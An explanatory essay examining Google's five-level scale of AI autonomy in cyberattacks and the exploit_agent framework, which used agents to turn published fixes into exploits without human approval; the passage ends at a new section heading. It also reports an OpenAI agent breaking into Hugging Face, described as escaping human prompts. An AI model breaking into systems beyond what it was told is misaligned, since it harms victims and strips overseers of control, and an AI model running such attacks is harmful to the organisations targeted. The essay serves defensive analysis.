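# Google's five-level scale of AI autonomy in cyberattacks

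## Who made the scale, and the terms needed to read it

Google grades cyberattacks on a five-level scale by how much of the work artificial intelligence (AI) does. On 16 November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, announced that attackers had reached the fifth level, at which AI carries out several stages of an attack. Google called the change a "critical inflection point" in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026). *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), an article in The Hill, calls the fifth level "Stage 5". Security specialists usually use "stage" for one step of an attack, so "Level 5" is less confusing.

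Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor wrote the report. Their unit's job is to find and counter threats to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and to its users and customers, whether from government-backed hackers, criminal networks or organised online propaganda. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) credits the report jointly to GTIG and Mandiant. Mandiant is Google's incident response unit, which organisations call in to work out what happened when they find intruders in their networks.

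Google also sells security products. Its November announcement promoted one of them, Google AI Threat Defense, as the company's answer to the rising risk, Mancini reported. Because Google both grades the attacks and sells protection against them, the evidence for each grade is worth examining, though its commercial interest is no reason to disbelieve the findings.

Google publishes the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* roughly quarterly. The edition of 5 November 2025 updated an analysis from January of that year. Further editions followed on 12 February, 11 May, 8 September and 16 November 2026, at intervals of 69 to 120 days. Google staff and the press also label editions by quarter. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a post about the GTIG team's work, Larsen calls the May edition "Q2 2026". The label gives the quarter of publication, but the events covered can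 be older. The February 2026 edition, for instance, mostly covers the last three months of 2025.

### What Google can see

In the May edition, Google named three sources: Mandiant's incident response work, Gemini (Google's family of language models) and GTIG's research. CyberInsider, a security news site, lists the same sources for September, except that activity detected by Google's platform defences replaces Gemini.

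Mandiant's investigators examine the victim's affected machines, the tools the intruder left behind, and the order and timing of the intruder's commands. After a criminal group tampered with several popular software packages in March 2026, Mandiant worked on numerous cases that traced back to the tampering, which let Google see how far one compromise had spread. This kind of work is good for establishing what an intruder did, but investigators mostly have to infer whether a person or a program decided to do it. They also see only break-ins that a victim noticed and asked them to investigate.

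When attackers misuse Gemini, Google can read what they typed. In the November 2025 edition, Google described an Iranian state-backed group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign. Sometimes Google also sees the attack that follows, which leaves little to guess. In February 2026, it reported that an unidentified group had used Gemini to search for email addresses and account details. Soon after the searches, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages meant to get the reader to give up a password or open a harmful file).

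Gemini's records don't cover an attacker who uses another company's model or runs one on private hardware, so GTIG has to judge from what the attacker produced. In May Google reported an attack script that it believed, with high confidence, criminals had developed with the help of AI, though probably not Gemini. Google based this on the code's textbook formatting, its many explanatory comments, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up for the flaw. These features are reasonable evidence of how someone wrote the script, but not of whether a person or an AI would have run it.

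GTIG's own research covers the rest. Its analysts follow advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language underground forums and take apart samples of malicious software. Researchers also find servers that attackers have left open to view, and the main evidence for Level 5, a system called exploit_agent, came from one of these. Such finds can show in detail what a tool does, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone has used it successfully. For example, one program that GTIG found in 2025 used Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, but Google saw no sign that the program, as found, could compromise a victim's network or device.

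### The stages of an attack

Security specialists call the whole sequence of steps in an intrusion the attack lifecycle. Mandiant's *Targeted attack life cycle* divides it into eight stages. Suppose a thief wants the guest records of a small hotel chain:

1. *Initial reconnaissance.* The thief studies the chain from outside, looking at its staff and at the software behind its booking website. The software turns out to be an old version.
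2. *Initial compromise.* Using a known flaw in that version, the thief gets a program to run on the web server. (Tricking an employee into opening a file would have done as well.)
3. *Establish foothold.* The thief installs a backdoor, a hidden way back in that will still work if the chain updates its software.
4. *Escalate privileges.* Access to the web server alone does not allow much. The thief gets hold of an administrator's password, and with it the administrator's rights.
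5. *Internal reconnaissance.* The thief looks around the network to learn which machine holds the guest records and who looks after it.
6. *Move laterally.* With the administrator's account, the thief logs in to that machine.
7. *Maintain presence.* The thief puts a second backdoor somewhere else, in case the staff find the first.
8. *Complete mission.* The thief copies the records and takes them out of the network.

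Mandiant acknowledges that real intrusions often depart from this order. For example, a vandal who only wants to deface the booking website is mostly done after the second stage.

Aldridge set out the model in a 2012 Mandiant paper, before the current kind of AI existed. He described the attackers as "sentient, human adversaries" who used malicious software only as a means to an end. Google's scale measures how far software has since taken over the work of those human attackers.

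### Flaws, fixes and exploits

The thief got in through a flaw in the booking software. An exploit is the code or method that uses such a flaw. Someone has to find the flaw and then work out how to use it to get in, which used to take a specialist.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix, so the maker has had zero days to respond. An n-day is a publicly known flaw, usually already fixed by the maker, that remains open on every system whose owner has not installed the update. Suppose the maker of the booking software learns of a flaw and publishes a fix on Monday, and the hotel chain installs it on Friday. An attacker who used the flaw on the Sunday before the fix used a zero-day, while one who used it on Wednesday used an n-day. By Saturday, neither could get into the hotel chain that way, though the maker's other customers may stay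 exposed for months.

The days between Monday and Friday matter for the November report because once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the software before and after it to find the flaw. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the fix protects only those who have installed it, and that automating the comparison could leave everyone else less time to install it. Such an attack doesn't need to be unusually brilliant. In Matthews's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026), John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

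Vanderlee told Information Age that the attackers in the new report had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit, and using it to get into organisations. Mandiant's list begins with a target and has no stage for the first two activities, which an attacker can do before choosing a victim. Only the third has a clear place on the list, as initial compromise. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, covers such preparation under "Resource Development", where Google filed the AI-assisted exploit of May 2026. The same three activities therefore make one stage on Mandiant's list and two in the MITRE catalogue, or three if finding and writing count separately. The choice of list can determine whether an attack meets a level that requires AI to carry out several stages.

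### Agents, and the people who start them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. In a chat window it only produces text, so the thief could ask how a piece of software works but would have to carry out each step by hand. An AI agent is a program in which the language model also chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out using software tools. The program runs each action the model chooses, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or gives up. If an attempt on the booking website produces an error message, the agent can read the message and try something else without anyone's help.

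A multi-agent framework is software that divides a task among several such agents and coordinates them. One agent might list the hotel chain's machines that are reachable from the internet, another might check them for known flaws, and a third might track what the others have tried. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the code and tools that people build around a model "scaffolding". It expects scaffolding to be what lets attackers chain stages together with far less human work.

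None of these terms specifies how much a person is still doing. In the February edition, Google defined agentic AI as systems that can carry out multi-step actions "without constant human oversight", which still allows frequent oversight. *Human in the loop* is a stricter term, meaning that a person must direct or approve steps while the attack is running.

Two thieves, Dana and Felix, have the same framework and both want the hotel chain's guest records. Dana enters the name of the chain and the goal, starts the program and goes to bed. By morning the agents have gone through all eight stages and the records are on her computer. Felix has set his copy to stop after every stage and show him what it has found. He then decides which machine to attack next, or tells it to try another password. Both attacks have a human behind them who picked the victim and is responsible for the theft, but only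 Felix is in the loop, because he makes decisions while the attack is under way.

The distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the coverage of the November report. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had automated the finding and exploiting of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Yet by Mancini's account, Level 5 involves at least one human operator. Both can be true if the operator is someone like Dana. Google's accompanying statement went further, describing attacks built "all without human involvement", which would not be true even of Dana's. Costello more carefully describes what Google had found as a system that works "without a person steering each step".

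In practice, many attacks fall between Dana's and Felix's. Dana might wake at three, see that an agent is stuck, correct one setting and go back to sleep. Felix might get bored and approve everything without reading it. An investigator might not be able to tell the two attacks apart from the hotel chain's records, since the same software sent the same kinds of commands in both. Long pauses between stages could suggest that the attack was Felix's, but a slow model or a deliberate delay would also cause them. The better evidence is on the attacker's side, in the framework's settings and the log of what the person typed and when. An investigator gets that evidence only if the attacker leaves a server exposed or the company running the model looks through its records.

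## What the five levels say

Google's wording of Level 5 determines whether Felix's attack counts or only Dana's does, but press reports include only some of that wording. Mancini reports that the threat reaches the fifth level once AI models have carried out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. The quoted phrase is Google's, but the rest, including the mention of an operator, is Mancini's paraphrase and may differ from the original.

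Mancini doesn't define Levels 1 to 4. Neither Otto nor The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* mentions levels, though both describe the same findings. The wording of Level 5 isn't enough to reconstruct the other four.

The definition of Level 4 would be the most useful to have, because it would show what an attack needs to reach Level 5. If Level 4 covers attacks in which AI carries out a single stage, an attack could reach Level 5 by adding a second stage, even if a person still approved everything. If Level 4 instead covers attacks in which AI carries out several stages and a person approves each one, the person would have to stop approving them for the attack to reach Level 5. Both guesses fit what Mancini reports, but Felix could reach Level 5 only under the first.

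### Earlier descriptions had no numbers

The scale seems to be a recent addition to Google's reporting. In March 2026, eight months before the November report, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) described how attackers had used AI during 2025. It divided the year into three phases and gave none of them a level:

- *Early 2025.* Attackers used language models to speed up manual work such as translation, research on targets and writing snippets of code. Less skilled attackers used them to make up for what they didn't know.
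- *Mid-2025.* Attackers began to connect models directly to their tools. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malicious software against Ukraine that asked a language model for commands to steal documents.
- *Late 2025.* Attackers showed a growing interest in AI agents, and an underground market for AI attack tools matured.

Each of these phases describes a part of the year and includes whatever was new in it, so the phases are not a first draft of the lower levels. A mature underground market, for example, is an important development, but it doesn't show how much of a given attack AI carries out.

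The March report also shows why defined levels would be useful. Mandiant wrote that by the end of 2025, attackers were moving from "human-in-the-loop use" towards "highly autonomous" attacks. In September, Google said it had not seen attackers deploy *fully* autonomous attack pipelines against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). The two statements are compatible, but readers can't tell from the wording how far "highly" is from "fully". Riley doesn't give a level for the September finding, and it isn't clear which edition of the tracker first used the numbers.

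### How many stages make "multiple"

Taken literally, "multiple" means two or more. Mandiant's list has eight stages, so Level 5 would cover an attack in which AI carries out two of them and a person does the other six, as well as one in which AI carries out all eight.

Two stages are within reach of current tools. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source multi-agent framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). A person supplies a target and an objective. A planning agent then divides the work among other agents, which look for exposed files and flaws on the target's website, test its login system, and try again if a defence blocks them. On Mandiant's list, these steps count as initial reconnaissance and an attempt at initial compromise. If the attempt succeeds, AI has carried out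 two stages before the attacker has seen any guest records.

The number of stages also depends on which list is used. Mandiant's list puts the three activities that Vanderlee said attackers had automated in a single stage, so those activities alone would not make exploit_agent's stages "multiple". Google presumably divides the stages more finely or counts some of the other activity it found on the same server.

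Level 5 is the top of the scale, so attacks that go further get no higher grade. If attackers who now automate two stages later automate all eight, their attacks will still be Level 5. An attack in which an AI picks its own victims would also be Level 5, as long as a person started it.

A stage also counts only if *AI* carries it out. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, broke into Windows machines around the world and encrypted their files for ransom, without anyone steering it from machine to machine. It would therefore be odd to call anything in 2026 the "first-ever fully automated cyberattack", as The Jerusalem Post does, unless "automated" means automated by AI. WannaCry's makers had written out every step in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found. An ordinary script that guesses passwords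 also follows steps written in advance, so if a person starts one by hand, it presumably adds nothing to an attack's level, however much work it saves.

### Who counts as the human operator

"At least one human operator involved" could mean several things. The simplest is that a person set up and started the attack. Dana is an operator in this sense, and so is anyone who types a target into ARTEX. Under this reading, the condition would exclude very few criminal attacks, since a criminal normally starts them, but it would exclude cases where an AI system breaks into something nobody told it to attack. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what Mancini describes as an escape from human prompts.

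"Involved" could instead mean that a person directs or approves steps along the way, as Felix does. Level 5 would then require AI to do the work of several stages under supervision, and the absence of a human in the loop, which featured in most of the headlines, would not be part of the definition.

The phrase might also be about headcount, but only if Mancini paraphrased loosely. A level for intrusions that once took a team and may now take one person would make sense. However, "at least one" sets a minimum, and a remark about saved labour would need a maximum, such as "as few as one".

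Finally, "at least one" may refer to attackers worldwide rather than people within one attack. Mancini writes that the threat reaches the level when such stages "have occurred", which seems to describe something analysts have now seen. On this reading, Google raised the level because at least one attacker had used AI for several stages, and the definition would not specify how closely that attacker supervised the AI.

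Of these, Google's own text best supports an operator who sets up the attack and starts it. In September, Google said it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines used against real targets, and in November it said it had. It presented the absence of a human as the new development, rather than an extra stage. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google rules out a human in the loop but not a human at the start. The system Google found also fits this reading. Information Age reports that once exploit_agent had identified a flaw, it could launch an attack without asking for approval or further instructions. But a comment in its configuration file explained where to enter the access keys, so somebody had to set it up. Matthews and Riley both call the person behind this system its "operator", which is the sense the word would need in Mancini's definition.

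However, these sentences all describe exploit_agent, which may do more than Level 5 requires, so they don't show the minimum for that level. Google may have defined Level 5 so that Felix qualifies and then found an attacker more like Dana.

Google's sentences also cover less of an attack than some of the reporting does. The statement with the phrase "without human involvement" lists three activities: scanning software updates, working out which flaw an update fixed, and building an attack. The sentence that Otto quotes also includes exploitation, the step where the attacker breaks in. Otto's opening describes an attack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involved at any stage. None of the sentences he quotes from Google makes that claim about the stages after the break-in, such as moving through the network or stealing data.

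### Stages and steering can pull apart

The definition seems to combine two quantities: how many stages AI carries out, and how much a person steers while it does so. They often rise together, since a person who trusts a program with more of the work tends to check it less. But they don't have to. Compare Felix with two other thieves who want hotel guest records:

- *Marek* has an agent that does one thing, which is to break into booking websites. He gives it a list of 400 hotels and goes to bed. In the morning he takes over by hand wherever it got in, and he had also chosen and studied the hotels himself.
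- *Felix*, as before, lets his agents carry out all eight stages against one hotel chain, but they stop after each stage and wait for his decision.
- *Ines* lets her agents study one hotel chain and break into its web server, without stopping to ask her anything. Then she does the other six stages herself.

| Attack | Stages AI carries out | Human decisions during those stages | Level 5 if a person may approve steps? | Level 5 if nobody may approve steps? |
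|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek's | 1 | None | No | No |
| Felix's | 8 | After every stage | Yes | No |
| Ines's | 2 | None | Yes | Yes, if the rule covers only the stages AI carries out |

If the definition lets a person approve steps, Felix and Ines get the same level, although AI did four times as many stages for Felix. If it doesn't, Ines ranks above Felix, although she did three-quarters of the stages by hand. Marek stays below Level 5 either way, although his agent worked through 400 hotels unsupervised and may have broken into more networks than Felix and Ines combined.

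Ines's grade is also hard to settle, because a person was in the loop for most of her attack, though not for the part that AI carried out. If Level 5 requires that nobody steers at any point between the start and the theft, her attack doesn't qualify. Google's description of exploit_agent is closer to her attack than to Dana's, since it rules out human involvement only up to the break-in.

The scale is still useful, but "Level 5" alone leaves out information an analyst often has. An analyst could write "two stages, nobody approving" or "eight stages, a person approving each" in little more space, and the difference matters to a defender. Against Felix, a defender may gain time whenever he is asleep or undecided. Ines's agents don't wait for her, so the defender has to act quickly until she takes over.

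### What Google is grading

A level could describe a single attack, a tool, a hacking group or the threat as a whole. Mancini seems to mean the threat as a whole, because he writes that the "threat level" has reached the fifth step of the scale. The title of Google's report similarly refers to "agentic threat activity" crossing a threshold, and its summary begins with attackers in general, who "increasingly move beyond basic prompting". In these passages, neither Mancini nor Google assigns a level to exploit_agent or the people behind it.

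But the definition describes an attack. Only an attack has stages that AI can carry out, and requiring at least one operator would be pointless for the threat as a whole, which has thousands. The easiest way to reconcile this with a level for the whole threat is to assume that Google's analysts grade individual attacks and give the threat the highest grade they have seen.

If so, a single well-documented attack is enough to raise the mark, however many simpler attacks there are. The fifth level can be reached while the typical attacker is still using a chatbot to correct the grammar in a phishing message. Riley's account of the November report suggests such a spread. Besides exploit_agent, it describes open-source frameworks that automate "discrete steps" of live intrusions, which is well short of running a whole intrusion. Google's companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*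 (2026), has the same tension between its title and its summary, which says attackers "are shifting" to autonomous attacks and so describes a change still under way.

Grading tools rather than how they are used would give different results. Dana and Felix use the same framework with only the settings changed. A tool's level would also describe what it can do, which may be far more than anyone has done with it. Riley reports that one attacker customised PentAGI, another open-source framework for penetration testing, and used it from late August to early October 2026 to scan organisations in Asia for flaws. Kidwai lists PentAGI among the frameworks that attackers use to automate different stages, including exploitation. Scanning alone is reconnaissance, so an analyst who graded the tool could arrive at a higher level than one who graded its documented use.

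A hacking group would be harder still to assign a level. The same group might let agents attack a hundred small websites on Monday and have its best people attack a ministry by hand on Tuesday. Google could rate the group by its highest level, its average or its most recent, but nothing in the coverage suggests that Google has chosen one of these.

### What the level leaves out

An attack can rate high on the scale and still fail. Matthews notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked, although researchers found stolen data on the server. Automation can also produce many failed attempts. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them. An agent that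 tried them all against a hotel's web server would be fully autonomous but might fail to break in. It isn't clear whether Google would say that the agent had carried out the stage or only attempted it.

The scale measures how much of an attack AI carries out, not how much damage the attack does. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England but used no AI, so it would not register on the scale. An agent that carried out all eight stages to steal trivial data would reach Level 5.

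An attack at a higher level may even be less stealthy. Agents that run without restrictions leave what Riley calls a "noisy forensic trail", which currently makes the frameworks easier to detect. Otto describes this as trading stealth for speed. A patient human intruder who uses AI only to translate documents would rate much lower on the scale but might stay in a network for months, while the owners might notice Dana's agents on the first night. This could change if attackers teach their agents to be quieter, but that improvement wouldn't change the level.

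The scale also doesn't measure how new the methods are. Kidwai says exposed passwords and missing updates are still the best ways in, which fits Hultquist's remark about known flaws. A high level doesn't imply a highly skilled attacker, either. According to Matthews, Google warned that these systems could let criminals with limited technical expertise carry out such attacks. If that happens, some of the people behind Level 5 attacks will know less about computers than people who attack by hand.

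### How other scales handle autonomy

The best-known scale of autonomy is for driving. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, the system drives, and the person has to take over when alerted. At Level 4, no one has to take over, but the system works only in certain conditions, such as one district of a city. At Level 5, it can drive wherever a person could.

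The SAE levels grade a feature of a car, such as a system for motorways, not a journey or the state of road traffic, so one car can have features at different levels. They also separate three things that Google's definition, as reported, combines: how much of the driving the system does, who deals with problems, and where the system works. Google's Level 5, as reported, requires far less than SAE Level 5, so someone who knows the driving levels could easily misread it as meaning that AI can now carry out any attack, anywhere, with nobody ready to help. On the SAE scale, exploit_agent would be closer to Level 4, because it worked alone on one kind of task, turning fixes for web software into attacks. Neither scale measures quality, so a car that drives itself everywhere but badly is still at Level 5.

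Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade only the steering. Their five levels, from lowest to highest, are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request, while an observer can only watch the agent or stop it. The number of tasks the agent carries out doesn't affect the level. Marek is an observer while his agent works through the 400 hotels, even though it carries out only one stage. Felix's agents carry out all eight, but he is an approver, or a consultant when the agents consult him on where to go next. The paper treats autonomy as something a designer chooses, separately from how capable the agent is, which suits a framework that Dana and Felix can set up differently.

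Their vocabulary is also a reason to be careful with Mancini's paraphrase. In their scheme, an "operator" is the user of the least autonomous agents and controls them directly. In Google's Level 5, the operator accompanies the most autonomous attacks on the scale. A reader who applied their meaning of the word to Google's scale would picture Felix, or someone even busier, but Google's text points to Dana.

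The usual reference for cyberattacks is the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which doesn't grade autonomy. When Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with the catalogue, every observation fitted an existing category. But the catalogue had no entry for letting AI coordinate the stages of an attack, change course as it went and act without human intervention, which was the behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart. Anthropic argues that the catalogue should be expanded to cover this. An analyst who used the current catalogue to record Dana's attack and Felix's would list the same methods for both.

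## Evidence from an attacker's server: the exploit_agent system

The most detailed public evidence for Level 5 comes from a staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and gathers stolen data. Its operator had left it exposed to the internet. GTIG found exploit_agent on the server, a multi-agent framework that turns newly published fixes into attacks on anyone who hasn't installed them yet.

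The framework monitors popular web applications, which are programs that run on a web server, such as the hotel chain's booking system. When a developer announces a fix, the agents compare the code before and after the fix. The changed lines show roughly where the flaw was. The agents use them to work out what an attacker could have done to the old version, then draft an exploit and run it. The agents make these comparisons continuously, so no person has to notice that a fix has come out.

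Suppose the booking system has 200,000 lines of code and the fix changes 40 of them. An agent looking for a zero-day would have to search all 200,000 lines without knowing whether they contained a flaw. An agent working from the fix can start with the 40 changed lines, where the developer has all but confirmed that something was wrong. Riley reports that GTIG thinks attackers may find n-days a more efficient use of language models because the material to study is finite.

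exploit_agent was connected to several language models. Some were frontier models, the most capable kind, which usually run on an AI company's computers. Others ran locally, on hardware of the attacker's choosing. An AI company can refuse a request, close an account and keep a record of what a customer asked for, and a local model avoids all of that. An attacker might therefore save the most incriminating requests for the local models, but the published accounts don't say how exploit_agent divided the work.

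The server also held data stolen from victims and separate scripts. Otto lists scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells. A webshell is a backdoor, a small program that an attacker leaves on a web server to send it commands later. One script removed webshells that other attackers had planted. That script would suit someone who breaks into websites through well-known flaws, because rivals have often broken in first.

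The stolen data matters because the code alone would not have shown that its owner was a criminal. Penetration testers use similar frameworks lawfully.

### A Russian speaker, but not a known group

The configuration file contains comments in Russian. Comments are for people, and programs ignore them, so their language is a fair guide to the intended readers. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes one that marks the place for the API keys as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a company's model and identifies the account to charge. Riley describes a comment with an instruction to put the keys "right here, not in the chat".

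That last phrase sounds like an instruction to somebody else rather than a note to oneself, so perhaps one person wrote the file and another filled it in. It also sounds like the comments that AI coding assistants write for their users, usually in the user's own language. If an assistant wrote it, "the chat" could be the conversation in which it was building exploit_agent for the attacker. "The chat" could equally be the framework's control window or a criminal group's messaging channel, and one translated line isn't enough to tell which. In each case, the person entering the keys probably read Russian.

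According to Information Age, Google concluded only that the comments suggested a Russian speaker may have "developed and/or operated" the framework. The "and/or" is sensible because criminals buy, share and copy each other's code. A Russian-speaking programmer could have sold exploit_agent to someone in another country who never removed the comments. Russian is also an everyday language for millions of people outside Russia, including many in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Israel.

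Comments are also easy to fake. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted traces in it that pointed to North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Language models make such deception even easier, since they can write Russian comments for anyone who asks. Nothing reported about exploit_agent suggests that its owner faked the comments. Still, to name a group, an analyst would want something more distinctive than the language of the comments, such as a server or a piece of code that the group had used before.

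GTIG did not name a group or state, but some press coverage was less careful. Stevenson's (2026) headline, *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, changed "Russian-speaking" to "Russian", and the article's picture pairs Google with Vladimir Putin.

The targets don't show that a state was behind the attacks either. Telemetry on the server (here, data about the machines under attack) suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. A government might want access to French newsrooms' systems, but an ordinary criminal would want the customer accounts on an entertainment site. The operator may also not have chosen France deliberately. If the flawed application was popular with French publishers and schools, agents that attacked every site running it would produce much the same pattern.

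### Which steps the agents carried out

The following table lists the steps in order, using Mandiant's eight stages plus the preparation beforehand and the use of the stolen data afterwards.

| Step | Who or what carried it out | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the framework and supplying model keys | A person | Who it was, and where the keys came from |
| Finding the flaw and writing the exploit | The agents | How often the exploits worked |
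| Initial reconnaissance | The agents, a script or a person | How the framework got its list of sites to attack |
| Initial compromise | The agents, by running the exploit | How many sites they got into, and whether the operator also got in by guessing passwords |
| Establish foothold | The webshell scripts | Who or what started them |
| Escalate privileges | Possibly the password-guessing script | Whether this happened at all |
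| Internal reconnaissance | A script | Who or what started it |
| Move laterally | Possibly the password-guessing script | Whether this happened at all |
| Maintain presence | The webshell scripts, including the one that removed rivals' webshells | Who or what started them |
| Complete mission | Unknown | Whether agents, scripts or a person copied the data |
| Using or selling the stolen data | Presumably a person | Whether anyone has done so yet |

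The biggest gap in the evidence is who started the scripts, since an agent can run a script as one of its tools. If exploit_agent broke into a website and then ran the webshell script on its own initiative, AI carried out the foothold stage as well. If the operator ran the script by hand, that stage doesn't count towards the attack's level. Otto, Markovic and Information Age all describe the scripts as found in addition to the framework, and none of them says that the agents used them.

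So the agents' share could be very small or very large. They may have carried out only one of Mandiant's eight stages, initial compromise, after preparing for it themselves. Or they may have picked out the vulnerable sites, run every script when it was needed and copied the data, which would be all eight stages. The published description is compatible with both, though the first needs fewer assumptions.

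A person must have supplied the access to the frontier models, but may not have paid for it. Matthews reports that Google also found criminals stealing and reselling access to paid AI services, and that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Stolen keys would appeal to anyone who wanted several models to read software updates around the clock, but it is not known whether this operator used any.

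Someone presumably also decided which applications to watch. It is less certain that a person picked the individual victims. The operator may have entered a list of French websites, or may have told the framework to find and attack any vulnerable sites. In the second case, the operator still made a very broad choice, but may not have known the victims' names until their data arrived.

### What the files can and cannot prove

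Code shows what a program would do when run, and a configuration file shows which options its owner chose, but neither shows that anyone ran the program or that it worked. To confirm either, an investigator needs logs of what the program did and when, or evidence from the machines it attacked.

The more careful descriptions of exploit_agent cover only what its code was built to do and include no successful break-in. Matthews writes that the software "was designed to" turn updates into attacks and "could then attempt" to use them. Craig Costello, the Queensland computer scientist, told Information Age that Google had found a system "set up to" go from a published fix to an attempted break-in.

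Vanderlee went further in the same article, saying that the attacker had automated the process as far as exploiting the flaw "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Taken literally, this means the system worked against more than one victim. Vanderlee's team has seen the server and can presumably support the statement, but the published accounts don't mention a log of a successful attack, so outsiders can't check it.

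The stolen data doesn't close the gap, although it's tempting to think so. Suppose the police open a server belonging to another thief, Tomas, and find a framework like exploit_agent next to the guest records of a French hotel. At least three histories would leave those files there:

- The agents broke into the hotel's website overnight and copied the records themselves.
- The agents broke in, and Tomas took over in the morning and copied the records by hand.
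- Tomas guessed an employee's password in September and stole the records. He installed the framework in October, and it has never worked.

Only the first history is an AI attack from start to finish, and the third isn't an AI attack at all. The police would compare times to tell the histories apart. If a log showed the framework sending an exploit to the hotel at 3:10 a.m. and the records arriving at 3:25, with nobody logged in to the server, the first history would be hard to deny. The hotel's own logs could confirm the times.

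The word "pilot" in the configuration file is a reason to take the third history seriously. If it means a trial, the operator may have been an established thief who was only starting to try out agents and had stolen much of the data before then. That would fit the ordinary hacking scripts on the same server. Vanderlee's statement suggests that the trial worked at least to some extent, but most of the data could still have come from older methods.

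Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached, so nobody outside the company can calculate its success rate. A framework that gets into one website in ten is a serious problem for everyone who is slow to update, while a rate of one in ten thousand would make it a nuisance. Even at the lower rate, it might still be worth running because it can work unattended.

One server is also weak evidence of how common such systems are. Google's statement refers to "threat actors" in the plural, but the evidence the press describes for this finding came from a single server, which its owner carelessly left open. More careful attackers may have similar systems that nobody has found, or exploit_agent may be unusual.

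No outside researcher seems to have checked Google's account against the files. Otto, Riley, Markovic and Matthews all rely on the company's report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Costello commented on the findings without confirming or disputing them, so Vanderlee's stronger wording in the same article isn't a reply to him.

### Was there really nobody in the loop?

The claim holds up well for the part of the attack between the fix and the exploit. exploit_agent ran its exploits without requesting approval, so its operator was in Dana's position, not Felix's.

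Automatic execution shows that nobody had to approve a step, but someone may still have intervened. People who run a trial tend to watch it and fix what goes wrong. If "the chat" was the framework's own control window, the operator also had an easy way to give the agents new instructions while they worked. Watching alone would not put the operator in the loop, but correcting the agents' exploits every evening would, at least for the exploits that needed correcting.

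The claim has little support for the stages after the break-in, because the published accounts don't show who or what ran them. Markovic and Lazzaroni, both in articles published the day after the report, claim much less than Otto, who describes an "end-to-end" attack. Markovic writes that at least one operation no longer needs a human to turn a new fix into a working attack, but doesn't say this about the later stages. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, describes the human role as limited, not absent.

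Google's predictions also fit the smaller claim better. In a passage that Markovic quotes, the researchers expect "reduced human involvement" as the tools and models improve, so they evidently think humans are still involved. The Ukrainian article *Компанія Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак* (InternetUA, 2026) relays a more specific forecast, citing the security news site BleepingComputer. GTIG reportedly expected relatively simple attacks with little or no human participation to appear within three months, and more complex attacks, in which agents carry out almost the whole lifecycle, to spread within six.

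The forecast makes more sense if GTIG's analysts believed exploit_agent had automated only the initial break-in than if they believed it had already run an entire attack alone. But the forecast is third-hand, and GTIG may have been predicting when such attacks would become common.

The word "first" needs a similar qualification. Vanderlee called this the first example "that we identified", which allows for earlier ones that Google missed, and cases in AI companies' own records could also be the first. The evidence supports only the claim that this is the first system Google has seen that goes from a published fix to a break-in without anyone's approval.

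### Which level the server supports

There is no public sign that Google assigned a level to the exploit_agent case. Mancini reports the fifth level without mentioning exploit_agent, and describes trends across several incidents. Readers have connected exploit_agent with the fifth level because both were announced in the same report.

The connection may still be right, because exploit_agent is the finding that Google presented as new and the one in which no person approves the steps. But Markovic also reports that attackers have used other frameworks to let agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions. If Level 5 allows a person to approve steps, those intrusions could have been enough for Google to announce that level without finding this server.

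Whether exploit_agent itself reaches Level 5 depends on how Google counts stages. If finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it count as separate stages, the system qualifies even under the strictest reading of the human role in them. Under Mandiant's list of stages, it qualifies only if the agents also found the sites or ran the scripts.

Google probably uses the first way of counting, since its analysts list those activities separately when they explain what was new. Counted that way, the code and configuration support the claim that the attacker built a Level 5 system. The claim that the attacker also carried out a Level 5 attack rests on Vanderlee's statement that the system got into organisations. Her statement is credible, but a log or a victim's records would be better evidence.

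## Evidence from investigated intrusions: where other campaigns fall

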